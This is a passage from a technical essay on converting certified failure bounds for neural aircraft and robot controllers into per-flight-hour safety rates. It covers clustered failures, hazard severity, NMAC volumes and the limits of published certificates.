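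The certificates of Žikelić and colleagues contain some information about duration. Each certificate is a nonnegative function of the state. It is at most 1 at every permitted starting state and at least $1/p$ throughout the unsafe set, where $p$ is the bound on the failure probability. The function's expected value falls by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ at every step until the run reaches the target or the function exceeds $1/p$. Since the function starts at no more than 1 and can't drop below zero, the average number of steps before one of these events is at most $1/\varepsilon$.

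This is an upper limit on how long the task takes on average, but a limit on the failure rate needs a minimum duration, because shorter trips mean more trips per hour. Physical limits can supply this minimum. If stations are 100 metres apart and the robot can't exceed 2 metres per second, a trip takes at least 50 seconds, so there are at most 72 trips and 0.72 expected failures per hour. The chaining condition still applies, so each target set must lie inside the permitted starting set for the next trip. These failures include trips that never finish.

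Instead of chaining short episodes, designers could certify one long horizon. A bound of 0.01 over an entire two-hour flight would be a far stronger claim than 0.01 over 10 seconds, since it allows only 0.005 failures per hour. But many bounds, such as the $\gamma + \beta H$ of Mathiesen and colleagues, grow with the horizon. With $\gamma = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.00008$, this bound equals 0.01 at 100 steps, passes 1 after about 21 minutes, at which point it no longer excludes anything, and reaches 2.88 after an hour. The chained bound always stays below 1, but it reaches 0.97 after an hour, which isn't much use either.

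Žikelić and colleagues point out that finite abstractions have a related problem, because the approximation error builds up at every step and the finite model has to grow as the horizon gets longer. They raise a similar objection to methods that certify each action separately as safe with a certain probability, because the errors again add up. If each action may be unsafe with probability $10^{-6}$, a controller that acts ten times per second can take an expected 0.036 unsafe actions per hour.

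### Exposure that varies

A controller may face different risks in different phases of flight. The FAA's division of the average flight into phases works for certificates as well as for components. If phase $j$ contains $n_j$ episodes with bound $p_j$, and the chaining condition also holds from one phase to the next, then

$$P(\text{failure during a flight}) \le 1 - \prod_j (1-p_j)^{n_j} \le \sum_j n_j p_j.$$

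Suppose a controller's failure probability per 10-second episode is bounded by $10^{-8}$ during 100 minutes of cruise and by $10^{-6}$ during 20 minutes of approach. The 600 cruise episodes contribute $600 \times 10^{-8} = 6 \times 10^{-6}$, and the 120 approach episodes contribute $120 \times 10^{-6} = 1.2 \times 10^{-4}$. The total is $1.26 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight, or $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$ per flight hour. Approach accounts for 95% of this bound, although it takes up only a sixth of the flight, so a better certificate for cruise would barely change the result.

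The average flight can be misleading. The FAA gives the example of a fluid leak that becomes critical only on flights longer than average. If half of all flights last one hour and half last three, the average is two hours. A leak that becomes dangerous after two and a half hours poses no risk on a two-hour flight, but it threatens half of all flights. In such cases the FAA requires applicants to use a better model of the flight. A controller whose position estimate slowly drifts would also need a better model, because the drift might take it outside its certified starting set only on longer flights.

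Average exposure also differs between operators. Littlewood stresses that reliability depends on the environment as well as the product, so different users may find the same software much more or less reliable. Suppose a neural controller fails on every approach to one unusual runway and nowhere else, and 1% of the fleet's landings take place there. The fleet averages 0.01 failures per landing, but an airline based at that runway would see far more than that, and most other airlines would see none.

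### Failures that come in clusters

Burns and Littlewood model failures as a Poisson process, in which failures occur independently and at a constant rate. Failures with a common cause, such as a storm or a defect, don't fit this model, even if the average rate is correct.

A controller that runs 360 episodes per hour with an average failure probability of 0.01 per episode averages 3.6 failures per hour, provided that someone restores the system after each failure. This holds if every episode fails independently with probability 0.01. It also holds if one hour in 100 is stormy, every episode in a stormy hour fails, and none fails in calm weather.

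| | Independent failures | Failures only in storms |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per hour | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a given hour | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Failures in a stormy hour | 3.6 on average | 360 |

Clustering of this kind makes an hour without failure more likely, so $(1-p)^n$ remains a valid lower bound on survival if $p$ is the average over all weather and episodes are independent once the weather is fixed. Other kinds of dependence can make survival less likely than $(1-p)^n$. Suppose a battery runs flat at an unpredictable point in every 100 episodes, causing exactly one to fail. Each episode has a failure probability of 0.01, but the chance of getting through all 100 is zero instead of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The limit $kp/D$ is correct in all of these cases, because expected values add regardless of dependence.

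If the state includes the weather and the battery charge, a certificate that holds from every permitted state rules out both the storm and the battery examples. It limits the failure probability of the next episode to 0.01 even in a storm. Failures can cluster when the certificate averages over a condition that episodes share.

Even the average can be wrong if the model treats a lasting condition as independent noise at each step. Suppose the controller fails only after ten strong gusts in a row, and 1% of all steps have a strong gust. If the model draws each gust independently, the probability of such a sequence in a 100-step episode is below $10^{-18}$. But if strong gusts actually come in storms that last for hours, nearly 1% of episodes fail.

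Defects in the controller also cause failures to cluster. Littlewood explains that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, so the uncertainty is about when that input will occur. A trained network with fixed weights likewise computes the same action whenever it receives the same input. If every aircraft in a fleet carries the same network, one weather system can trigger the same failure on many of them within an hour. The average failure rate per flight hour may still be acceptable, but the failures aren't spread across the fleet as independent ones would be.

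A hidden hardware fault can put the controller at risk for many episodes in a row. MathPages gives an example of a hidden fault that occurs seven times in a fleet's life and leaves the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. If mechanics find it after ten flights each time, 70 flights are exposed to the danger, but if they inspect only every 10,000 flights, the same seven faults expose 70,000. A miscalibrated sensor that feeds a neural controller would likewise expose more episodes the longer it went undetected.

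MathPages distinguishes average risk from specific risk, which concerns how the risk is distributed between flights. The FAA separately limits some concentrated risks. If a hidden failure and one further failure would together be catastrophic, applicants must assume the hidden one has already occurred. The remaining failures that could then cause the catastrophe must have a combined probability of about $10^{-5}$ per flight hour or less. An aeroplane can therefore meet the average objective of $10^{-9}$ and still be unacceptable because too much of its risk falls on a few flights.

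Clustering matters most when engineers multiply probabilities. The FAA's guidance lists the probability of a crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing as $10^{-2}$ per flight. Suppose that a neural controller fails in 1% of landings and a backup in 0.1%. If the failures are independent, both fail in one landing in 100,000. If both fail only in strong crosswinds, with the same average failure rates, the controller must fail in every such landing and the backup in one in ten. Both then fail in one landing in 1,000, which is 100 times more often. The FAA therefore expects applicants to show that a weather condition and a system failure are independent before multiplying their probabilities, or to account for the dependence.

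## Does the certified unsafe set match a hazard that engineers would classify?

The rates in the previous section measure how often the system enters the unsafe set. Safety objectives limit how often failure conditions occur, and engineers classify those conditions by their effects on people. If the unsafe set doesn't correspond to a failure condition, the two rates describe different events, even if episodes are correctly converted to hours.

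### From effects on people down to components

Aircraft engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. They list the aircraft's functions, work out how each one could fail, and classify each failure condition by its worst credible effect. This classification sets the safety objective for that condition.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, follows this process for an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera films the route ahead while the aircraft taxis, and when a neural network detects a No Entry sign, the system warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. (The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out.) The warning helps to prevent serious accidents, such as entering a one-way taxiway from the wrong end or rolling onto a road. Its loss still counts only as a minor failure condition, with an objective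 of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour, because the pilots have to look for the signs anyway. The same network would presumably get a stricter objective if nobody else were watching for signs.

Engineers then draw a fault tree, with the failure condition at the top and its possible causes below. If any one of several causes is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when these are small. If all the causes must occur together, they multiply the probabilities, provided the causes are independent. In Pai's tree, the warning malfunctions if the flight warning system gives a wrong indication, if hardware fails at random or if the braking controller malfunctions. The braking controller can malfunction because the sign detector misses a sign or reports one that isn't there. Engineers can work down the tree to divide the objective among the components, or up it to check that the components'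 failure probabilities combine to an acceptable total.

A proof about a neural controller starts with a region of the state space and does not assign it a severity class. Before adding the result to a fault tree, an engineer has to identify the event the region represents and trace its consequences for the people on board or nearby.

### Where the set and the hazard differ

Entering the unsafe set may not cause an accident, and its severity can depend on the width of the pavement. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, study an unmanned aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its distance from the centreline as it taxis along a runway. Their example safety requirement is that the aircraft stays within 5 metres of the centreline. If an aircraft's outer wheels are 4 metres from its middle, the outermost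 wheel is 9 metres from the centreline at that limit. On a runway 45 metres wide, the wheel still has 13.5 metres of pavement beyond it, so the deviation is harmless. On a taxiway 15 metres wide, the wheel is already off the pavement, which is an excursion.

A reach-avoid certificate counts unfinished runs as failures, so the failures it allows may be harmless. If a neural controller lands an aircraft in the touchdown zone with probability at least 0.99, the remaining 0.01 may consist entirely of safe go-arounds, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again, or entirely of crashes. An engineer who has only this certificate must give the whole 0.01 the severity of the worst outcome. A separate certificate that covers only the unsafe set would avoid this, but the engineer would still have to assess the unfinished runs. Some of them are dangerous, because an aircraft that never lands will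 run out of fuel. Even a delayed return to the planned route can matter. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the technology and its regulation, points out that unmanned aircraft may need automatic ways to rejoin their flight path without causing new conflicts.

Some hazards are not represented in the modelled state. Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, study how Amazon's delivery drones should dodge a crewed aircraft detected less than a kilometre away. The calculation covers the drone and one intruder. A swerve could also take the drone into a building or another drone's route, so they confine it to a tube around the planned path, usually no more than a few tens of metres across. This restriction is sensible, but it works only if the tube is clear, and a proof about the distance to the intruder would not rule out a collision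 with a crane inside the tube.

Other missing hazards involve people. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, frequent unnecessary alerts can tire pilots and make them distrust the system, so evaluators measure alert rates separately from safety. An unsafe set defined by positions and speeds can't represent a pilot ignoring alerts. *Collision Risk Modelling of Air Traffic* (2003), from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, argues more broadly that air traffic safety depends on interactions between operators, procedures and equipment, which indicators for isolated parts don't capture.

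A component can work while the hazard remains uncontrolled, as happened in January 2025 when a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. The jet's collision avoidance system, TCAS, warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that TCAS performed as intended in this accident.

### The probability of harm given entry

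When entry and accident are different events, the certified probability needs a correction. Let $U_1, U_2, \dots$ be the unsafe sets that represent different hazards. Then

$$P(\text{accident}) = \sum_i P(\text{enter } U_i) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{enter } U_i).$$

Suppose a taxiing aircraft leaves the pavement in one run out of 1,000, and 2% of these excursions injure someone. Suppose it also hits a parked aircraft in one run out of 100,000, and half of these collisions injure someone. The excursions contribute $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and the collisions $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so the probability of injury is $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ per run. Collisions are 100 times rarer than excursions but account for a fifth of the injuries. Safety objectives differ by severity, so an engineer would calculate this probability separately for each class of harm.

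The formula is exact if every accident involves entering exactly one of the sets. If one run can enter several sets, the sum may count the same accident more than once and so overstate the risk. If accidents can happen without the system entering any of the sets, the sum understates the risk, and improving the certificates will not correct this.

Certificates supply only the first factor in each term. The second has to come from accident records, experiments or further modelling, and may have several parts. For example, the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center has a model of encounters between drones and crewed aircraft that estimates the probability of a collision separately from the probability of a death given a collision. Multiplying a certified bound by the second factor gives a proved upper limit only if the second factor is also a proved upper limit. If the second factor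 is an estimate, so is the product.

The probability that a dangerous encounter causes harm can also change with the controller. Suppose that, without avoidance manoeuvres, 100 encounters bring two aircraft dangerously close and five of them end in collision. A new controller resolves 90 of the 100, but all five collisions are among the other ten. The probability of collision given a dangerous encounter has therefore risen from 0.05 to 0.5. Multiplying the ten remaining encounters by the old probability would give an estimate of 0.5 collisions instead of five.

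Callari and colleagues' measure could hide this effect. They count the simulated encounters that end in a collision or with the aircraft closer than a set distance, then divide by the same count without any manoeuvre to get the risk ratio. A lower ratio is better, but because it combines both outcomes, it doesn't show whether collisions fell as much as close passes did.

### Aircraft separation

The standard unsafe set for collision avoidance is larger than the set of collisions. In simulations, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are simultaneously less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* says this definition lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point, because detecting an NMAC doesn't require knowing the aircraft's shape. NMACs are also more common than collisions, so a simulation of a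 given size measures their frequency more accurately. A proof doesn't count events, so it doesn't benefit from their being more common. It does benefit from treating aircraft as points, because the state in a small plant model rarely includes an aircraft's shape or bank angle.

The dimensions are partly a matter of convention. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces them to an FAA study group that analysed pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses from 1968. In *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues report that the group specified only a distance of 500 feet in any direction. They trace the present shape to a 1983 safety study of TCAS, where the main consideration was the size of the aircraft that would carry the system. Weinert and colleagues found no technical justification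 for making the volume five times as wide as it is high.

Researchers usually assume that at most one NMAC in ten is a collision. Weinert and colleagues report that this is a historical assumption, and that an empirical study by Kochenderfer and others found the true share to be probably lower. A rough calculation shows where a figure of this size could come from. Imagine two airliners as boxes 120 feet wide and 40 feet high, and assume that every combination of horizontal and vertical miss distance inside the NMAC limits is equally likely. The boxes collide if their centres pass within 120 feet horizontally and 40 feet vertically, which has a probability of

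$$\frac{120 \times 40}{500 \times 100} = 0.096.$$

Real airliners fill only a small part of such a box, so the true probability should be lower. For two drones 10 feet wide and 2 feet high, the same calculation gives 0.0004. Weinert and colleagues therefore propose a smaller volume for encounters between small drones. They estimate that about 10% of entries would be collisions if the limits were 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. The probability of harm given entry therefore depends on both the set and the aircraft.

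It also depends heavily on how close the aircraft tend to pass, as a dispute about TCAS shows. In some encounters, TCAS told a pilot to climb or descend, the other aircraft moved the same way, and TCAS failed to reverse its instruction in time. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, examined eight such events. The aircraft missed each other by an average of 4,860 feet horizontally and 223 feet vertically. Eurocontrol assumed that all miss distances up to these averages were equally likely, and so put the probability of an NMAC at

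$$\frac{500 \times 100}{4{,}860 \times 223} \approx 0.046.$$

Kuchar, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *White Paper on SA01 Near Mid-Air Collision Risk Modeling*, found an error in this reasoning. If the miss distances were evenly spread between zero and 4,860 feet, their average would be 2,430 feet. Doubling both limits gives the observed averages and reduces the probability to 0.012. The even spread was also doubtful. In US radar records of 21,615 close encounters, 14% of the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally, whereas an even spread would imply 23%. Kuchar and colleagues concluded that Eurocontrol's figure was at least eight times too high.

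If one NMAC in ten is a collision, the probability of a collision in such an event is 0.0046 on Eurocontrol's figures and about 0.0006 on theirs. Both values are uncertain because few of the radar encounters are likely to have involved the TCAS fault, and Kuchar and colleagues had no suitable data on vertical distances. One of the eight events was the 2002 collision over Überlingen. That share of one in eight is probably far too high, because a fatal accident is much more likely than a near miss to be included in such a collection.

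Suppose the unsafe set in the running example is the NMAC volume, and an episode is one encounter with another aircraft. The certified failure bound is 0.01 per encounter. If one NMAC in ten is a collision, the bound on collisions is about 0.001 per encounter. With one encounter per 1,000 flight hours, this gives at most $10^{-6}$ collisions per flight hour. Reaching $10^{-9}$ would require a certified bound of $10^{-5}$ per encounter. Counting only the NMACs that are collisions makes the required bound ten times looser, but 0.01 is still 1,000 times too high.

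Some studies multiply by another factor to account for protection that their model leaves out. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), on the control of air taxi traffic, multiplies the number of simulated NMACs by the probability that an NMAC is a collision, and then by 0.005 to represent an on-board collision avoidance system. This second factor makes the estimated risk 200 times smaller. It is valid only if the on-board system works equally well in the encounters that the traffic control failed to resolve, which may be unusually difficult.

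### Nested sets with different severities

Collision avoidance engineers also use a set larger than the NMAC volume, called loss of "well clear", in which aircraft are no longer comfortably far apart. Under one definition, given in *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025), aircraft lose well clear when the predicted horizontal miss distance is at most 4,000 feet, the vertical separation is at most 450 feet, and a measure of the time until they meet is at most 35 seconds. Before two aircraft collide, they lose well clear and then enter the NMAC volume.

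Each of these sets can have its own severity class. Weinert and colleagues call an NMAC "hazardous" and a collision "catastrophic", which are also the names of aviation's two highest severity classes. An assessor might classify a loss of well clear as "major". The table uses these classes and the assumptions of the running example, in which the certificate covers the NMAC volume.

| Event | Assumed class | Objective per flight hour | Limit from the certificate, per flight hour |
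|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of well clear | Major | $10^{-5}$ | None |
| NMAC | Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Collision | Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-6}$, if one NMAC in ten is a collision |

A certified bound for one set also holds for every set inside it, because a run can't reach the inner set without entering the outer one. The probability of a collision is therefore at most 0.01 per encounter, even without an estimate of harm. The certificate doesn't limit the probability of entering larger sets, so the aircraft could lose well clear in every encounter without violating the bound.

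The objective for the innermost set may be the hardest to meet. Under its own severity class, an NMAC may occur up to $10^{-7}$ times per flight hour. But if one in ten NMACs is a collision, NMACs must be limited to $10^{-8}$ per flight hour to keep collisions at $10^{-9}$. The two limits are equal if one NMAC in 100 is a collision, and if the share is smaller, the NMAC objective is stricter.

Designers could avoid the estimated ratio by certifying a separate bound for the inner set. The same supermartingale certificate might cover both sets. Such a certificate, like that of Žikelić and colleagues, is a nonnegative function that doesn't rise on average along runs. If it starts at no more than 1, the probability that it ever reaches a value $c$ is at most $1/c$. A function that is at least 100 throughout the NMAC volume and at least 10,000 wherever the aircraft touch would prove bounds of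 0.01 for an NMAC and 0.0001 for a collision. However, this function must also not rise on average inside the NMAC volume, a condition that a certificate for that volume alone doesn't have to meet. The plant model also has to describe the aircraft's shapes, or at least boxes large enough to contain them.

### From a runway sign to a miss rate per image

Pai's braking example shows how engineers can derive a requirement for a neural network from a failure condition. An earlier safety assessment had limited the probability that the sign detector misses a sign to $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so Pai halves this to $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Pai calls the result a limit per taxi operation, although the halving in effect makes it a limit per sign. Since an average flight lasts four hours, the two signs contribute $10^{-4}$ missed signs per flight hour, a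 tenth of the objective for the minor failure condition.

The detector examines 12 consecutive images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, in any order. The number of images depends on how soon the crew must receive the warning. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) travels 46 metres during a pilot's reaction time of 3 seconds. It then needs another 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the network has to detect signs from 85 metres away, that leaves about 19 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. Twelve images in that time is about ten per second.

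The detector fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. Let $p$ be the probability that it misses the sign in any one image. If the images fail independently, the number of misses has a binomial distribution, and

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

The formula gives the target of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ when $p$ is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which gives $5 \times 10^{-5}$. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would then be good enough for a detector that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

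The result is sensitive to both the threshold and the miss rate. The earlier assessment required only five detections and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19, based on a different probability distribution. Pai's formula gives $4 \times 10^{-4}$ for that combination, twice the target.

Pai derives further requirements from the same model, including a limit of 0.187 on the share of missed images in any window of 12 and a minimum number of test images. All of these requirements cover only missed signs. Pai acknowledges that they are too optimistic because they leave out false alarms, which Pai plans to add later.

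### When the images fail together

The 12 images show the same sign within about a second, from nearly the same angle and in the same light. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. The table shows how much this could matter. In every row, the network misses the sign in 10% of all images, but the misses are distributed differently.

| How the misses are distributed | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the target |
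|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.00005 | One quarter |
| With a correlation of 0.1 between any two images of a sign | 0.008 | About 40 times |
| 1% of signs missed in every image, the other misses independent | 0.010 | About 50 times |
| All 12 images of a sign always missed or detected together | 0.1 | 500 times |

The second row assumes that each sign has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Pai gives no measured correlation, so readers can't tell from the paper which row is closest to reality. But if the network independently misses 10% of images of ordinary signs, it takes only about one sign in 6,700 that it can never recognise for the detector to exceed its target.

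Pai concedes that the images are not independent but defends the formula with two arguments. First, Pai argues that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must later verify the detector on realistic, correlated image sequences against both the limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and the miss rate per image. Second, random behaviour lies between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst case, in which it is always wrong. Pai concludes that requirements based on random behaviour meet the safety objective by construction and describe the worst case that is still tolerable.

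The first argument is sound as long as engineers test whole sequences against the limit for missed signs. That test is much more demanding than measuring a miss rate of 0.1, since it has to detect failures that may occur only once in 5,000 signs. The second argument fails because all four rows of the table lie between always right and always wrong and meet the requirement of 0.1 per image, but only the first meets the safety objective. The miss rate per image is a useful goal for the people who train the network, but meeting it isn't evidence that the detector is safe enough.

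If a plant model draws a new, independent camera error at every step, a certificate based on it doesn't account for lasting causes of error such as a dirty lens. The earlier model with independent gusts left out storms in the same way.

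## What failure probabilities have been certified for neural controllers?

Badings and colleagues have certified failure bounds as low as $10^{-6}$ per episode for neural controllers. This is 10,000 times lower than the bound in the running example, but the models have only two or three state variables. Before comparing this bound with an aviation target, it helps to know how the proof works and whether the modelled systems could have failed at all.

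### How a supermartingale certificate limits failure

Žikelić and colleagues call their certificate for reach-avoid claims a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is the nonnegative function from the section on failure rates, and one can read its value $V(x)$ as the level of danger in state $x$. Let $\rho$ be the probability of success that the certificate should prove, so that $1-\rho$ is the certified failure bound. For permitted starting states $X_0$, unsafe set $X_U$ and target set $X_T$, the function has to satisfy

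$$V(x) \le 1 \ \text{ on } X_0, \qquad V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-\rho} \ \text{ on } X_U,$$

$$E\big[V(x_{t+1}) \,\big|\, x_t = x\big] \le V(x) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for } x \notin X_T \text{ with } V(x) \le \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. With $\rho = 0.99$, the level for the unsafe set is 100.

The bound follows from tracking the value of $V$ along each run. Let $L = 1/(1-\rho)$. If a run reaches the target before $V$ reaches $L$, its value is set to 0 from then on. If $V$ reaches $L$ first, the value is fixed at $L$. The average value over all runs starts at no more than 1 and never rises. If a fraction $q$ of runs have reached $L$ after any number of steps, they contribute $qL$ to the average, so $qL \le 1$ and $q \le 1-\rho$. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with one euro, can't borrow and plays only unfavourable games has at most a 1% chance of ever holding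 100 euros.

With probability one, a run eventually reaches the target or enters the unsafe set, because the average number of steps before one of these happens is at most $1/\varepsilon$, as the section on failure rates explained. The probability that a run reaches the target without entering the unsafe set is at least $\rho$.

An invented example shows how tight the bound can be. A vehicle moves along a line in steps of one metre, towards a cliff with probability 0.3 and away from it with probability 0.7. It starts 20 metres from the cliff, and its target is 5 metres behind the start. Let $x$ be the distance it has moved towards the cliff, and take $V = 2^x$ as the certificate. The average value after one step is $(0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{2})V = 0.95V$, so $V$ falls on average. At the cliff, $V$ is $2^{20}$, or about 1.05 million, which gives a failure bound of $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$.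 The exact probability is $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$, about 22 times lower. Changing only the certificate, to $2.3^x$, still meets the conditions and lowers the bound to $5.8 \times 10^{-8}$.

### The bound for a fixed horizon

Proofs of safety over a fixed number of steps $H$ often use a barrier certificate, a nonnegative function $B$ that is at most $\gamma$ on the starting states and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and whose expected value rises by at most $\beta$ per step. The quantity $B(x_t) + \beta(H-t)$ then doesn't rise on average, and it starts at no more than $\gamma + \beta H$. By the same argument as before, the probability of entering the unsafe set within $H$ steps is at most $\gamma + \beta H$. Mathiesen and colleagues use this bound.

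The allowance $\beta$ makes it possible to certify systems that are certain to fail eventually, such as those with normally distributed noise, but it can also make the bound very loose. *LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) presents software that builds barrier certificates from recorded transitions. Its simplest example has no neural controller and a single state variable, which halves at every step and then receives a small normally distributed disturbance. The system starts within 0.5 of zero, and the unsafe set begins at 0.9 on either side. The software found $\gamma = 0.006$ and $\beta = 0.004$, and certified safety over 15 steps with a probability of about 0.93.

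A simple estimate puts this system's true probability of failure over all 15 steps below $10^{-10}$. From the worst starting state, 0.5, the variable moves to 0.25 before the disturbance is added, so failure at the first step would require a disturbance above 0.65, which is at least 6.5 standard deviations. Failure is even less likely at later steps. The certified bound of 0.07 is more than 500 million times the true probability. Most of the bound comes from the allowance of 0.004 per step, which adds up to 0.06 over 15 steps.

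### Why high probabilities were expensive

A certificate has to meet its conditions at infinitely many states, but a computer can check only finitely many. The verifier therefore divides the state space into small cells and checks a stricter condition at the centre of each one. To extend the result to the rest of the cell, it uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. For a cell of size $\tau$ with centre $\tilde{x}$, Badings and colleagues require

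$$E\big[V(x_{t+1}) \,\big|\, x_t = \tilde{x}\big] < V_{\text{min}} - \tau K,$$

where $V_{\text{min}}$ is a lower bound on $V$ within the cell. The constant $K$ combines the steepness of the certificate, the plant model and the controller. A steeper certificate has a larger $K$ and so needs smaller cells.

Certifying a higher probability $\rho$ requires a steeper certificate $V$, because $V$ must rise from 1 to $1/(1-\rho)$ between the starting states and the unsafe set. In one test system, these sets are 1.15 units apart, so the slope must reach at least about 3.5 for $\rho = 0.8$ and about 870,000 for $\rho = 0.999999$.

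Badings and colleagues avoid this by training a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The logarithm must be at most 0 on the starting states and at least $\ln(1/(1-\rho))$ on the unsafe set. For a failure bound of $10^{-6}$, this lowers the required level from a million to about 14, and the minimum slope in the same system from 870,000 to 12. In the cliff example, $2^x$ becomes the straight line $0.69x$.

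The average still has to fall on the original scale, so with $V$ now standing for the logarithm, the third condition becomes

$$\ln E\big[e^{V(x_{t+1})} \,\big|\, x_t = x\big] \le V(x) - \varepsilon.$$

This is stricter than requiring the average logarithm to fall, because rare jumps to high values count for more, but the much smaller slope outweighs this effect. In a worked example with $\rho = 0.9999$, Badings and colleagues can use cells of size 0.001 where a direct check would need 0.000015. Because the cells are more than 60 times as wide, fewer are needed, by a factor of at least 3,600 in two dimensions and about 13 million in four.

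Badings and colleagues also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks. The usual method multiplies together the largest amplification from each layer, as if the strongest signal always passed through the most influential neuron. They instead weight each neuron by its effect on later layers. They also split the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, into half its input plus half the input's absolute value. The first term is linear, so they can combine neighbouring layers for that part of the signal before measuring the amplification. For a small example network, the usual method gives a constant of 10, and theirs gives 4, which is the exact value.

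### What Badings and colleagues certified

Their program alternates between a learner, which trains the certificate, and a verifier, which either accepts the certificate or returns states where it fails. The learner then uses these counterexamples to adjust both the certificate and the controller, so the certified controller may differ from the one that reinforcement learning produced. In the main experiments, the initial training also penalised controllers whose output changes sharply with the state, because they are harder to certify.

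Badings and colleagues ran each experiment with ten random seeds and counted the experiment as failed if three or more runs had not finished within 30 minutes. On all four tasks with two state variables, they certified success with probability 0.999999. On two tasks with three state variables, they certified 0.999999 for a chain of three integrators and 0.9999 for a robot moving in a plane. In preliminary tests on a drone model with four state variables, they certified 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but only for five of the ten seeds.

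The paper compares its method with its own reimplementation of the earlier method by Žikelić and colleagues, and reports that the reimplementation's results were generally competitive with the original ones. On the pendulum, the reimplementation took 721 seconds to certify a success probability of 0.8 and failed at 0.9, whereas the new method certified 0.999999 in 137 seconds.

Both improvements contributed. With logarithms alone, the program still certified 0.999999 on the pendulum but only 0.99 on a harder version of the linear task. With the tighter Lipschitz constants alone, it certified only 0.9 on the pendulum and nothing on the harder linear task.

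The success rate also depended on how the initial controller was trained. Badings and colleagues repeated the two-variable tasks with controllers trained by four other reinforcement learning algorithms and dropped the penalty on steepness. The program still certified a probability of 0.999999 in most cases, but some controllers needed different settings, and longer training tended to make certification slightly slower.

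### Can these systems fail at all?

The program took not much longer to certify high probabilities than low ones. On the first linear task, it needed 47 seconds for 0.8 and 42 seconds for 0.999999. On the pendulum, it needed 77 and 137 seconds. A simple explanation is that failure may be impossible in these models. If the systems really failed about once in a million episodes, the certificate would have almost no slack at 0.999999, and such similar times would be surprising.

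The noise in every task is bounded. Each disturbance follows a triangular distribution, which never exceeds a fixed size. The published definitions therefore make it possible to check whether some controller could succeed for every possible value of the noise. For all five tasks certified at 0.999999, a simple rule does so:

- In the linear task, the system starts at most 0.05 outside the target. A push of 0.2 towards the centre brings it into the target in one step.
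- In the harder linear task, an obstacle lies between the start and the target. A full push moves the second state variable to about −0.5, which takes the system around the obstacle. The rule holds it there until the first variable has passed −0.2, and then a push of 0.9 the other way lands the system in the target. (The rule is mirrored for starts on the other side.)
- On the pendulum, the motor can set the angular velocity to within 0.02 of any value between −5 and 5 in a single step. Aiming for −0.6 until the angle is below 0.19, and then for −0.15, reaches the target within seven steps from the right-hand side.
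- In the obstacle avoidance task, steering straight for the centre reaches the target within six steps. The system never moves more than 0.6 from the horizontal axis, and the obstacles begin at 0.7.
- For the chain of three integrators, a push of 0.205 towards the centre reaches the target in one step.

These rules are not the trained networks, so the certified controllers could still fail on rare occasions. The calculation shows only that the tasks can be done without risk. A bound of $10^{-6}$ on such a task is correct for the closed loop, but it isn't evidence that the method can measure small risks where they exist. A better test would be a system whose lowest achievable failure probability is known to be, say, $10^{-5}$. A good method should certify a 0.9999 probability of success for that system, and no sound method could certify 0.999999.

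If failure is impossible, a proof of that would be more useful than a bound of one in a million. A reach-avoid supermartingale can't provide that proof when there is an unsafe set, because the level $1/(1-\rho)$ becomes infinite at $\rho = 1$. Other certificates can, and Zhi and colleagues used one to prove that their cart and pole stays safe with probability 1 when the observation errors are small.

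The verifier checks the average decrease of the trained certificates only where their logarithm is below 14, so higher values don't prove stronger bounds than the published ones. Badings and colleagues report that the logarithmic certificates take values of up to 75, but this does not establish a failure probability bound of $e^{-75}$, or about $10^{-33}$.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that the theorem behind these certificates also assumes that no disturbance can carry the system out of the region where $V$ is defined. If a disturbance can, the prover has to treat everything outside the region as unsafe. The pendulum's region ends at 0.7 in both variables, but a full push from the motor takes the angular velocity to 5, the highest value the model allows, in one step. The guarantee therefore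 also depends on the trained controller never pushing the system out of the region, or on the certificate covering the states outside it.

### More difficult noise and weaker bounds

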